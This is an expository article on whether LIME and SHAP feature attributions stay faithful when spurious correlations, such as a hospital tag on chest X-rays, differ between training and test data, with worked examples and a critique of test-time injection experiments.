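# How faithful LIME and SHAP explanations are when spurious correlations differ between training and test data

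## What LIME and SHAP compute, and how training and test data can differ

LIME and SHAP explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. Each takes a trained model and one input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, and gives every feature of that input a number called its *attribution*. The attribution is positive if the feature pushed the model's output up and negative if it pushed the output down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In their general form, both methods use the model's outputs on altered copies of the input and don't require access to its internals.

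People often use attributions to check whether a model relies on something it should not, such as a *spurious correlation*, meaning an association between a feature and the target (the quantity the model predicts) that has no basis in the task and may appear or vanish between data sets. Suppose a hospital group trains a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One of its hospitals puts a small lettered tag in the corner of every image and also receives the sickest patients, so tagged images show pneumonia more often than untagged ones. The tag has no medical meaning, but the model may still use it. Later, that hospital may drop the tag, or the other hospitals may adopt it. The question is whether the attributions are still *faithful* after the correlation changes, meaning that they match what the model does with its inputs.

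### LIME

LIME approximates the model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a linear model simple enough for a person to read. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the input as a string of ones and zeros, where a one marks a part as present and a zero marks it as absent. In a text the parts are words; in an image they are superpixels, contiguous patches of similar colour. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching parts off at random, runs the model on each copy, and weights each copy by its closeness to the original. It then looks for the linear function g that minimises

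Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, z is an altered copy, z′ is the string of ones and zeros representing that copy, π(z) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty on complicated explanations. The coefficients of g are the attributions. In the original version, the penalty limited g to at most K non-zero coefficients, with K small enough for the user to understand the explanation.

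The details differ by type of data, and they affect the score a tag would get. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default procedure for images. LIME makes 1,000 copies of the image. In each copy, every superpixel has a one-in-two chance of being filled with its own average colour. The weight of a copy depends only on the share of superpixels filled in. Under the paper's formula, a copy with a tenth of them filled in gets a weight of 0.98, and a copy with half filled in gets about 0.50. LIME then fits a linear model and shows the user the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

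When LIME weights the altered copies almost equally, a superpixel's coefficient comes to twice the difference between the model's average output with that superpixel intact and its average output over all copies. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a superpixel the model depends on can therefore score near zero if its colour is already close to the replacement colour. For example, replacing a plain white sticker with its own average colour leaves it unchanged. The user can choose a fixed replacement colour instead, such as black. The coefficients also depend on how the image is segmented. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 only when every pixel of some shape is bright. They found that if the shape falls across p superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1) when black is the replacement. A tag within one superpixel would score about 1, but if the same tag were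 split across three, each would score about 1/4, even though the model had not changed.

According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), LIME alters a text by picking a random number of distinct words and deleting every occurrence of each. It generates 5,000 altered texts by default. A free parameter, the bandwidth, controls how quickly an altered text's weight falls as more words are deleted. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to set the bandwidth, yet it can change the sign of a word's score. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25.

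LIME can't simply remove a numerical value, such as a patient's temperature, from a row of a table, so it needs a data set to generate replacement values. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, explain that LIME takes this data set from the user and cuts each numerical column into four bins at its quartiles. To make an altered row, it picks a bin at random for each column and draws a value from a bell curve confined to that bin. A column counts as "present" if the new value falls in the same bin as the original. The data set need not be the one that trained the model, so an analyst can feed LIME test data. But LIME draws each column independently, so if two columns rise and fall together in the data, "there is no trace of it in the resulting sampling" (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020). The neighbourhood is also rather wide, since by their formula a row that shares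 no bin with the original still has about half the weight of one that shares them all.

### SHAP

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley in 1953 worked out a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the features and the payoff is the prediction. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. With d features in all, the attribution of feature i is

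φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The fraction looks forbidding but has a simple reading, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, spell out. If the features arrive one by one in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. So φᵢ is the average change in output when i arrives, over all possible orders.

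With two features there are only two orders. Suppose the X-ray classifier reacts to a shadow on the lung and to the tag, and gives these probabilities of pneumonia: 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with the shadow alone, 0.3 with the tag alone and 0.9 with both. We want to explain an X-ray that has both, and "unknown" means, for now, that the shadow or the tag is missing from the picture. If the shadow arrives first, it raises the output from 0.1 to 0.5, and the tag then raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. If the tag arrives first, it raises the output from 0.1 to 0.3 and the shadow adds the remaining 0.6. The averages are:

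- shadow: ½ (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5
- tag: ½ (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3

They sum to 0.8, which is the gap between the output for this X-ray (0.9) and the starting point (0.1).

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, these are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and the starting point sum to the model's output. A feature absent from the input scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever else is present, that feature's score does not fall. LIME's scores lack at least one of these guarantees because its weights are chosen by a rule of thumb.

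The formula requires v for all 2^d sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee therefore also proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates the same values with a weighted linear fit much like LIME's. The main difference is that LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, while Kernel SHAP gives more weight to copies that keep almost all or almost none of the features, because these are most informative about a feature's separate effect. With ten features, a copy that keeps one of them has a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014.

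### Background data

Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so SHAP has to fill in values for the features it treats as unknown. The SHAP software's documentation describes the usual solution, in which the user supplies *background data* and SHAP replaces an unknown feature with its values from that data, then averages the model's outputs. The background data can be the whole training set, a summary of it, or a single reference input. The starting point is then the model's average output over the background data, and the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and that average.

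A SHAP score is thus relative to the background. The scores below are for the same tagged X-ray and classifier under different backgrounds.

| Background data | Average output | Score of shadow | Score of tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shadow, no tag | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| No shadow, every image tagged | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Half with both, half with neither | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

When every background image has the tag, SHAP gives the tag a score of zero even though the classifier reacts to it, because SHAP never runs the classifier on a version of the image without a tag. An analyst who took background images only from the hospital that adds the tag would therefore miss the model's dependence on it.

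Smaller shifts have similar but smaller effects. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its background average. If a tag adds 0.4 to the output and 10% of the training images carry tags, a tagged image has a tag score of 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.36 against the training background. The score falls to 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.20 against a test set where half the images carry tags.

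The table uses the *marginal* value function, which fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. The *conditional* value function instead fills them in based on the known ones. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that confusion between the two has misled users of SHAP.

### Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP

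Experiments on LIME and SHAP often include related methods for comparison. One is *occlusion*, which covers part of the input and scores that part by how much the model's output drops. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by sliding a grey square across an image.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents Integrated Gradients, a method that moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. At each point, it computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's total change from baseline to input.

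*Gradient SHAP* repeats this with baselines picked at random from a set the user supplies. According to the documentation for Captum, a software library of explanation methods, Gradient SHAP also adds random noise to the input, and its results approximate SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear.

All of these methods need something to stand in for an absent feature. In Integrated Gradients this is a baseline input, and changing it can change the scores. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature scores ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 1.

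### Four combinations of training and test data

The tag can go together with pneumonia in the training images, in the test images, in both or in neither.

| Correlation present in | What the model is likely to do with the tag | What follows on the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | Use it to predict | Accuracy falls; a faithful explanation shows the tag |
| Test only | Little or nothing | Predictions hold up; a faithful explanation gives the tag a score near zero, although the tag tracks the disease |
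| Both | Use it to predict | Accuracy looks good for a bad reason; a faithful explanation shows the tag |
| Neither | Little or nothing | Nothing to detect; a control for the other cases |

A *shortcut* is a spurious correlation that the model learned in training and uses to predict. Shortcuts are hardest to detect when the correlation holds in both training and test data, because the usual check, accuracy on held-out data, cannot reveal them. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from a collection of newsgroup messages. The word "Posting", which came from the message header, appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the class "Atheism". A classifier that told atheist from Christian messages reached 94% accuracy on held-out texts, but LIME showed that it relied on "Posting" and similar artifacts. In messages from other sources, the correlation would presumably disappear,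 so it would hold only in the training data.

The test-only case is less familiar, partly because nobody would expect it to do harm, but it is useful for testing the explainer. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built their experiments on it in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* They add a correlated feature only after the trained model is in use, and treat any resulting change in the attributions as a fault of the explanation method. This reasoning assumes that the tag is an *ignored feature*, one whose value never changes the model's output, and the absence of a correlation in training does not guarantee that. If tags appeared at random in the training images, the training data contained evidence that they don't help predict the label. If no training image carried a tag, training did not determine how the model would respond to a bright rectangle in the corner, and it might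 respond strongly.

A change in the tag's attribution between training and test images can have different causes. The model may respond to the tag. The explainer may have used data in which the tag and pneumonia occur together, for instance as background data, so that the score reflects the data more than the model. Or the explainer may have erred, perhaps because it drew too few samples. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of distinguished between side effects of altering the input, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Experimenters who build the data or the model themselves can more easily tell these causes apart, because they can check directly whether the output changes when the tag does.

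### Three standards for an explanation

An explanation is faithful if its attributions agree with what the model does with its inputs, whether or not that is sensible. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) judge explanations by a different standard, the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if a non-zero attribution always indicates that the feature is associated with the target. A third standard is plausibility, meaning that the explanation looks right to people who know the subject.

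When the classifier that learned the tag as a shortcut is tested on images where tags occur at random, an explanation that gives the tag an attribution of 0.3 is faithful, because removing the tag lowers the output. The explanation fails the association standard, because the tag is unrelated to pneumonia in these images, and a radiologist would also find it implausible. If a classifier ignores the tag but the tag and pneumonia occur together in the test images, the same attribution is unfaithful but meets the association standard.

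Haufe and colleagues do not specify a data set in their definition, which matters mainly when training and test data differ. An explanation that highlights the shortcut meets the definition on the training images but not on the test images. They argue that debugging, scientific discovery and the choice of interventions all need features that carry information about the target, and that LIME and SHAP also give scores to suppressors, which help a model only by removing noise from another feature. This argument seems right for scientific discovery but is less convincing for catching a shortcut, since a method that met the definition on the new test images would have to give the tag a score of zero and so hide the dependence that an auditor is looking for.

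Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness, and the two are easy to confuse. One common evaluation measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object in an image. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the surroundings may also contribute to the prediction. In an image of a cabbage butterfly, their method also marked the leaf under it. If the tagged X-rays were evaluated with a box around the lungs, an explanation would score higher for leaving out the tag, whether or not the classifier used it.

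The same problem can arise with a *ground-truth attribution*, the correct answer that an experimenter knows from having built the data or the model. Tan and colleagues, for example, accept the causal features of the data, boxes around objects or chosen words as the ground truth. Comparing an explanation with this ground truth measures faithfulness only if the model learned to use those features and no others.

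## What theory says about a feature the model ignores

The faithful attribution for a feature the model ignores is zero. If such a feature becomes correlated with the target in the test data, its score should in theory stay at zero under the usual form of SHAP and, apart from sampling error, under LIME for tabular data. The score should change under another form of SHAP and can change very slightly under LIME for text.

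### The dummy property

An explanation method has the *dummy property* if it gives every ignored feature a score of zero. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proposed this as an axiom. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) states that feature i must score zero if changing its value never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. This condition includes combinations of values that never occur in the data.

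SHAP with the marginal value function gives a score of zero to any feature i that the model ignores. For any set S of known features that leaves out i, SHAP computes v(S ∪ {i}) by holding feature i at its actual value, and v(S) by filling it in from the background data. The two calculations are otherwise the same, and the model's output does not depend on i, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = 0. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of such differences, so it is also zero. This holds whatever the correlations in the background data, so an ignored tag still scores zero if an analyst replaces a training background with a test background in which the tag tracks the disease perfectly.

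Shapley's theory has a similar-sounding axiom, which says that a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. Every variant of SHAP satisfies it, but the axiom is about the value function v, while the dummy property is about the model f. Under the conditional value function, a feature the model ignores can change v because its value carries information about features the model uses. Janzing and colleagues resolve the apparent paradox this way, and conclude that a non-zero conditional score does not imply that the model depends on the feature.

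### A worked example with two correlated features

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the model ignores x₂. Suppose the two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation r. We want to explain the output for the input (1, 1).

With the marginal value function, v is 1 whenever x₁ is known and 0 otherwise, so the attributions are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

With the conditional value function, only one of these four numbers changes. If we know that x₂ = 1, our best estimate of x₁ is r, so v({2}) = r. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives

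- φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 0) + (1 − r)] = 1 − r/2
- φ₂ = ½ [(r − 0) + (1 − 1)] = r/2

| Correlation r | Marginal attributions (x₁, x₂) | Conditional attributions (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.4 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 0.8 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Now suppose the features were uncorrelated in training but have a correlation of 0.8 in the test data. If the analyst estimates the conditional expectations from the training data, the attributions stay at (1, 0). If the analyst estimates them from the test data, the attributions become (0.6, 0.4). With the model and the input fixed, the score of x₂ therefore depends only on which data the analyst uses. The score can also be negative, as if the ignored feature had lowered the prediction. At the input (1, −1) with r = 0.8, the conditional attributions are (1.4, −0.4).

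Chen and colleagues show the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The marginal version gave body mass index no importance, while the conditional version gave it some and reduced the importance of the other features.

A study that reports using "SHAP" may have used either the marginal or the conditional version. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) write in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Kernel SHAP is conditional by definition but marginal in practice. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, originally estimated conditional expectations from the share of training rows that reached each leaf, but it could not credit ignored features because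 the trees hold no information about a feature they never split on. An ignored feature gets credit when an analyst explicitly models the dependence between features. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland (2019) developed several ways of doing this, such as sampling the missing features from a normal distribution conditioned on the known ones.

### Arguments for the two value functions

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version with a causal argument. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers that someone feeds into the model. In the world, a patient's weight may affect blood pressure. Inside the computer, each input can be set separately, and the inputs are the only causes of the output. To find the effect of some inputs, we fix them and let the others vary as they usually do, without conditioning on the fixed ones:

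E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

Here T is the set of fixed inputs, Y is the output and "do" marks an intervention. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The argument requires no causal knowledge about the world, because it concerns only the model. Lundberg and Lee had treated the marginal value function as an approximation of the conditional one, accurate when features are independent. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal function was the right quantity, and that Aas and colleagues were wrong to replace it with a better estimate of the conditional one.

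The main argument for the conditional version is that it avoids running the model on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a data set whose third column is the product of the first two. To treat the third column as unknown, the marginal version fills in values that are not the product, so it runs the model on rows unlike any it was trained on. The model's outputs on those rows may be arbitrary, but they still affect the scores.

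Suppose, as an extreme case, that x₁ and x₂ were always equal in training. The models x₁, x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ then make identical predictions on the training data. With background averages of zero, their marginal attributions at (1, 1) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (11, −10). These differences matter little if inputs with unequal features never occur. But if the correlation may break after training, an input such as (1, 0) can occur, and the three models will output 1, 0 and 11. The marginal attributions reveal this difference between the models, which accuracy on the training data cannot. The objection is therefore weakest when correlations differ between training and test data, and strongest in cases like the product column, where the inputs in question can never occur.

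There is also a causal argument for giving a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, consider a model f = x₁ + x₃ that ignores x₂, where x₂ determines x₃. Changing x₂ in the world would therefore change the prediction, so a score of zero for x₂ could mislead someone looking for a way to change it. Chen and colleagues add that conditional scores can help reveal bias, since a model that excludes a sensitive feature may still depend on it through proxies. Both points seem right, but they concern what a feature does or indicates in the world. If the question is whether the model responds to x₂ as an input, zero is still the correct answer.

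Another difficulty is that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Take the same model, and let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, with x₃ a copy of x₂. At (1, 1, 1) the conditional attributions are ½ for x₁ and ¼ each for x₂ and x₃. If the analyst drops the ignored x₂ from the list, the attributions become ½ for x₁ and ½ for x₃, so x₃ appears twice as important although the model has not changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function could differ for this reason. They conclude that neither value function is satisfactory, and they doubt that Shapley values are suited to measuring feature importance at all.

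Chen and colleagues are more permissive. They call the marginal version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data", and argue that the choice depends on the application. In the first of two supporting experiments, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and replaced up to ten features with their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, as expected, because replacing a feature with its average in such a model changes the log-odds by exactly the marginal score. In the second, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because conditional scores are also spread across correlated genes that the fitted model had left out.

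The gene experiment is about scientific discovery, though, not faithfulness. The marginal version is better for finding out whether a classifier uses a tag. The choice between versions matters most in the cases considered here because, as Sarpong and Commey note, the two agree only when the features are independent.

### LIME on tables, images and text

LIME has no conditional version, but its linear fit could assign some of a used feature's credit to an ignored one if its altered inputs preserved the correlation between them. For tables they don't, because LIME draws each column independently.

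Garreau and von Luxburg proved that tabular LIME gives an ignored feature a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. The proof uses the fact that whether the ignored column keeps its original bin is independent of what happens in the other columns. Weighting the rows does not introduce a dependence, because the weight of an altered row is a product with one factor per column. The weighted average output is therefore the same whether or not the ignored column keeps its bin, which makes its coefficient zero. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a wine-quality data set with a model that did not use the last six features, and found that those six coefficients were scattered around zero. In their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), tabular LIME also correctly identified which two of ten features a linear model used.

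The theorem assumes many altered rows, no preliminary selection of features, and an input within the range of the data supplied to LIME. The last assumption could fail when the test data differ from the training data. For example, if the analyst gives LIME the training set and a test patient's temperature is higher than any in that set, the theorem does not apply.

For images, the formula that Garreau and Mardaoui derived for equally weighted copies gives a coefficient of zero to a superpixel the model ignores, because the average output is the same whether or not that superpixel is intact. The default weights do not split into one factor per superpixel, so the coefficient may not be exactly zero when the model responds to combinations of superpixels. With dozens of superpixels, though, the weights introduce only a weak dependence between any two of them, so the coefficient should remain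 very close to zero.

Sampling error is probably a bigger concern. With 1,000 equally weighted copies, the standard error of a coefficient is about 0.06 times the standard deviation of the linear fit's residuals. Among 70 ignored superpixels, a few will have coefficients larger than twice their standard error by chance. LIME usually shows five superpixels, so an ignored patch can appear in the explanation if the model relies on fewer than five.

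Text is different because LIME first picks how many words to delete and then which ones, so deletions are not independent. In a text of 20 distinct words, LIME deletes any given word from about 53% of the altered texts, but from 67% of those that lack another given word. The linear fit corrects for most of this dependence. Mardaoui and Garreau show that if the model only checks whether a single word is present, that word scores 1 and every other word scores exactly 0.

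The correction is incomplete when words interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise. For a text with d distinct words and equally weighted copies, Mardaoui and Garreau's general formula gives each ignored word a score of −1/(d(d − 1)) and each of the two used words a score of ½ − 1/(d(d − 1)). With 20 words, the scores are about −0.003 and 0.497. With five words, they are −0.05 and 0.45. More samples will not remove this error, but it is negligible except in very short texts.

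Some text models also respond to words whose coefficients are zero. Many represent a text as a vector of word frequencies scaled to a fixed length, so deleting any word raises the scaled frequencies of the rest. Mardaoui and Garreau find that LIME nevertheless gives words with zero coefficients scores close to zero in such models.

### When the model has learned a slight dependence

Few trained models ignore a feature completely. Even if a feature has no relation to the target in the population, chance correlations in the training set usually give it a small coefficient. In a linear regression on 100 rows, with features and noise of standard deviation 1, the coefficient of such a feature has a standard error of about 0.1.

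Suppose training produced the model f = x₁ + 0.1·x₃, even though x₃ was unrelated to the target in the training data and averaged 0 there. In the test data, x₃ equals 0.8·x₁. This is a *test-time correlation*, meaning a spurious correlation present in the test data but not in the training data. For a test input with x₁ = 3, x₃ is 2.4, so the output is 3.24, whereas it would be 3 if x₃ were 0. Marginal SHAP with background averages of zero gives x₃ an attribution of 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24, which is faithful because x₃ changed the output by that amount. An experimenter who assumed the correct attribution was zero, because x₃ was unrelated to the target in training, would wrongly count this as an explainer error.

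Conditional SHAP gives a very different answer on the test data. Because each feature now determines the other, knowing either one is enough to predict the output of 3.24, so SHAP splits the credit equally and gives each feature 1.62. Only 0.24 of the score for x₃ comes from the model's response to it, and the remaining 1.38 comes from the correlation in the data.

### Ways a test-time correlation can change an explanation

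Attributions can change in at least five ways when a correlation appears in the test data, but not all of these affect a feature the model ignores.

| Route | What happens | Score of an ignored feature |
|---|---|---|
| Model response | The model has some dependence on the feature, and the feature takes new values | Does not apply |
| Conditional value function | SHAP credits the feature for what it reveals about other features | Moves away from zero |
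| Explainer fitted to test data | Background averages or LIME's bins come from the new data | Stays at zero with marginal SHAP or tabular LIME |
| Unrealistic perturbed inputs | The explainer runs the model on combinations absent from the training data | Stays at zero if the model ignores the feature on those inputs too |
| Sampling error | The explainer uses too few altered copies | Varies randomly around zero |

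Fitting the explainer to test data can greatly change the scores of features that the model does use. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg show that a feature's LIME score is its coefficient times the average difference between the mean of the input's bin and the means of the other bins. Suppose the model is f = x₁, the input has x₁ = 3.8, and LIME uses four bins. With training data spread evenly from 0 to 4, the input falls in the top bin and x₁ scores 2. With test data spread evenly from 0 to 8, the same input falls in the second bin and x₁ scores −1.33, although the model has not changed.

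Simple checks can separate most of these routes. Changing the feature in the original input and running the model again shows whether the model responds to it there. Repeating the explanation with a new random seed shows the size of the sampling error, and repeating it with training data instead of test data shows how much the score depends on the data supplied. Unrealistic inputs are harder to deal with, because a model may respond to a feature only in combinations that the explainer has created. For example, a tag that has no effect on any real X-ray might change the model's output when half the lung is greyed out. The resulting score would correctly describe the model's behaviour on the altered images but be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones.

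### The impossibility theorem

The dummy property guarantees that a feature the model ignores scores zero under marginal SHAP. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferring the model's behavior from the score, as people often want to do, can fail badly. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. *Completeness* means that the scores sum to the output minus its average over the background data. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

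Fix an input, a feature and an interval around that feature's value. An analyst sees only the attributions and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that the output stays constant as the feature moves within the interval, or that it rises. Call the first the null hypothesis. The specificity of the analyst's rule is the lowest probability of accepting the null hypothesis over all models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it over all models for which the alternative is true. The theorem states that

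specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, with 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. By completeness, the feature's SHAP score is the model's output at the input minus its average output over the background data. We can choose any behaviour in an interval around the input, then raise or lower the function outside that interval until the average gives whatever score we want. We therefore cannot infer the model's behaviour near the input from the score. The argument requires background data with values outside the interval and a family of models flexible enough to allow these changes, such as neural networks of moderate size but not linear models.

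This is consistent with the dummy property, which applies to features that never affect the output. The theorem considers models that are flat within an interval but may vary outside it, and such models can have any score. An exact, non-zero marginal SHAP score therefore proves that the model responds to the feature somewhere among the inputs SHAP constructs, but not necessarily near the input being explained.

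Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to this kind of non-local credit. They call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. In one of their examples, a function outputs 1 if x₁ is 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1. At the input (0, 0, 1), x₁ = 0 alone guarantees an output of 0, so x₂ and x₃ are irrelevant. Yet their Shapley values are −0.042 and 0.083, because both features can affect the output when x₁ is 1. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. The non-zero score helps an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier ever uses the tag, even if the tag did not affect this patient's prediction.

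A score of zero is weaker evidence. A feature that the model uses can score zero because it matches the background data, as the tag did when every background image had one. Opposite effects can also cancel. Suppose a tag raises the output from 0 to 0.2 when there is no shadow on the lung, but lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 when there is one. For an X-ray with both, the tag's SHAP score is ½ (0.2 − 0.2) = 0. The theorem does not cover LIME, which can also give features the model uses scores near zero. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model with ten features at an input near the centre of the data, and changing the number of bins from four to five brought all ten LIME coefficients close to zero.

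Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image data sets. One task was to identify features that changed the output unusually much when varied within 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results are weak evidence about tags, because the task involved small changes to single pixels, whereas a tag covers many pixels and is either present or absent. The theorem is also weaker for a feature with only two values, since an interval that contains both leaves no background values outside it.

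They recommend varying the feature directly and observing the output instead. If the output cannot change faster than the input, their formula implies that five random settings of a single feature are enough to detect a 1% response to a 5% change with 92% probability. For ten features varied together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that similar reliability takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

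## Adding a correlated feature only at test time: tabular, image and text models

Tan and colleagues added a correlated feature to tabular, image and text data after training. They compared explanations with and without it, using LIME, SHAP and occlusion, among other explainers. If the models had ignored the feature, all three methods should have scored it at or very near zero, at least with the marginal version of SHAP.

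The attributions moved towards the injected feature. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that such explanations partly rationalise the output instead of describing how the model reached it, which they call explanatory inversion. Their conclusion depends on the models not using the injected features, and there are good reasons to think they may have.

### The three data sets

The tabular task is a regression with six features. Some of them determine the target and the others are distractors. The model receives the distractors as inputs during training, when they are unrelated to the target. For the test, Tan and colleagues overwrite one distractor xⱼ with

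xⱼ′ = 0.8·y + ε

where y is the target and ε is random noise. The 0.8 is a slope, not a correlation. If the target has standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation σ, the correlation is 0.8s / √(0.64s² + σ²). With σ = 0.5, for example, it is 0.85 when s = 1 and 0.98 when s = 3.

In the image task, a network learns to tell circles from squares. After training, Tan and colleagues brighten a corner pixel in the images of one class, which serves as a simple version of the hospital tag.

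In the text task, the keywords "apple" and "banana" should decide how the model classifies a sentence. After training, Tan and colleagues insert "peach" into 95% of the positive sentences.

| Data | What the model should use | Injected feature | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | The features that determine the target | A distractor, now 0.8 times the target plus noise | Already an input, but unrelated to the target |
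| Images | The shape | A bright corner pixel in one class | New to the network |
| Text | "Apple" and "banana" | "Peach" in 95% of positive sentences | Close in meaning to the keywords |

Tan and colleagues define the injected feature in two ways, computing it from the target in one place and from the model's own output in another. If the true target is 5 and the model predicts 3, the feature's value before noise is 4 under the first rule and 2.4 under the second. The two rules give similar values when the model is accurate, but they suit different questions. The first creates a spurious correlation in the data, while the second ties the feature to the prediction even when the prediction is wrong. The second rule makes sense in a study of whether explanations follow the model's output, but it has no obvious counterpart in a hospital, where staff tag X-rays without consulting the classifier.

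### How far the attributions moved

In the tabular case study, the injected feature's attribution rose. The other case studies illustrate the same kind of shift, towards the corner pixel in images and towards "peach" in text. Tan and colleagues also give examples from CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. These examples are more realistic, but we don't know which pixels a network uses in a photograph, so they can illustrate a shift without showing whether it is an error.

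The main measurement is the cosine similarity between the attributions and a ground-truth attribution taken from the design of the data. For an attribution vector a and a ground truth g, it is

cos(a, g) = Σ aᵢgᵢ / (‖a‖ · ‖g‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of its summed squares. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors are proportional and 0 when they are at right angles. On the tabular data, injecting the feature lowered it by 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the explainer, and the lowest value afterwards was 81.4%.

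These changes are modest. The explainer that ended at 81.4% started no higher than 86.8%, so it was at least 13 points short of a perfect match before the new correlation was added. In terms of angle, its attributions were at least 30 degrees from the ground truth before the addition and about 35 degrees afterwards. Whatever caused the original gap had a larger effect than the new correlation.

Cosine similarity is also rather insensitive, however, so the injected feature may have received a fair amount of credit. Suppose that its score was zero before the injection, that the other scores did not change, and that the similarity started at 87%. If the new score is t times the length of the vector of all the other scores, the similarity is divided by √(1 + t²). A fall of 3.5 points requires a t of 0.29, and a fall of 5.4 points requires 0.37. For example, if the other scores were 3 and 4, their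 vector would have a length of 5, and the injected feature would have a score between about 1.5 and 1.8. A reader of the explanation would notice a score of that size, but it would be far from dominant, since a score equal to the length of that vector would have cut the similarity to about 62%.

Tan and colleagues also ran a control with a linear model, and the injection had almost no effect. Linear regression tends to give a useless column a coefficient near zero. With 1,000 training rows, and features and noise of standard deviation 1, a distractor's coefficient would typically be about 0.03 in magnitude. If the injection gave the distractor values around 2.5, its score would be around 0.08 in magnitude. Next to other scores with a combined length of 2, that would lower the cosine similarity by less than 0.001.

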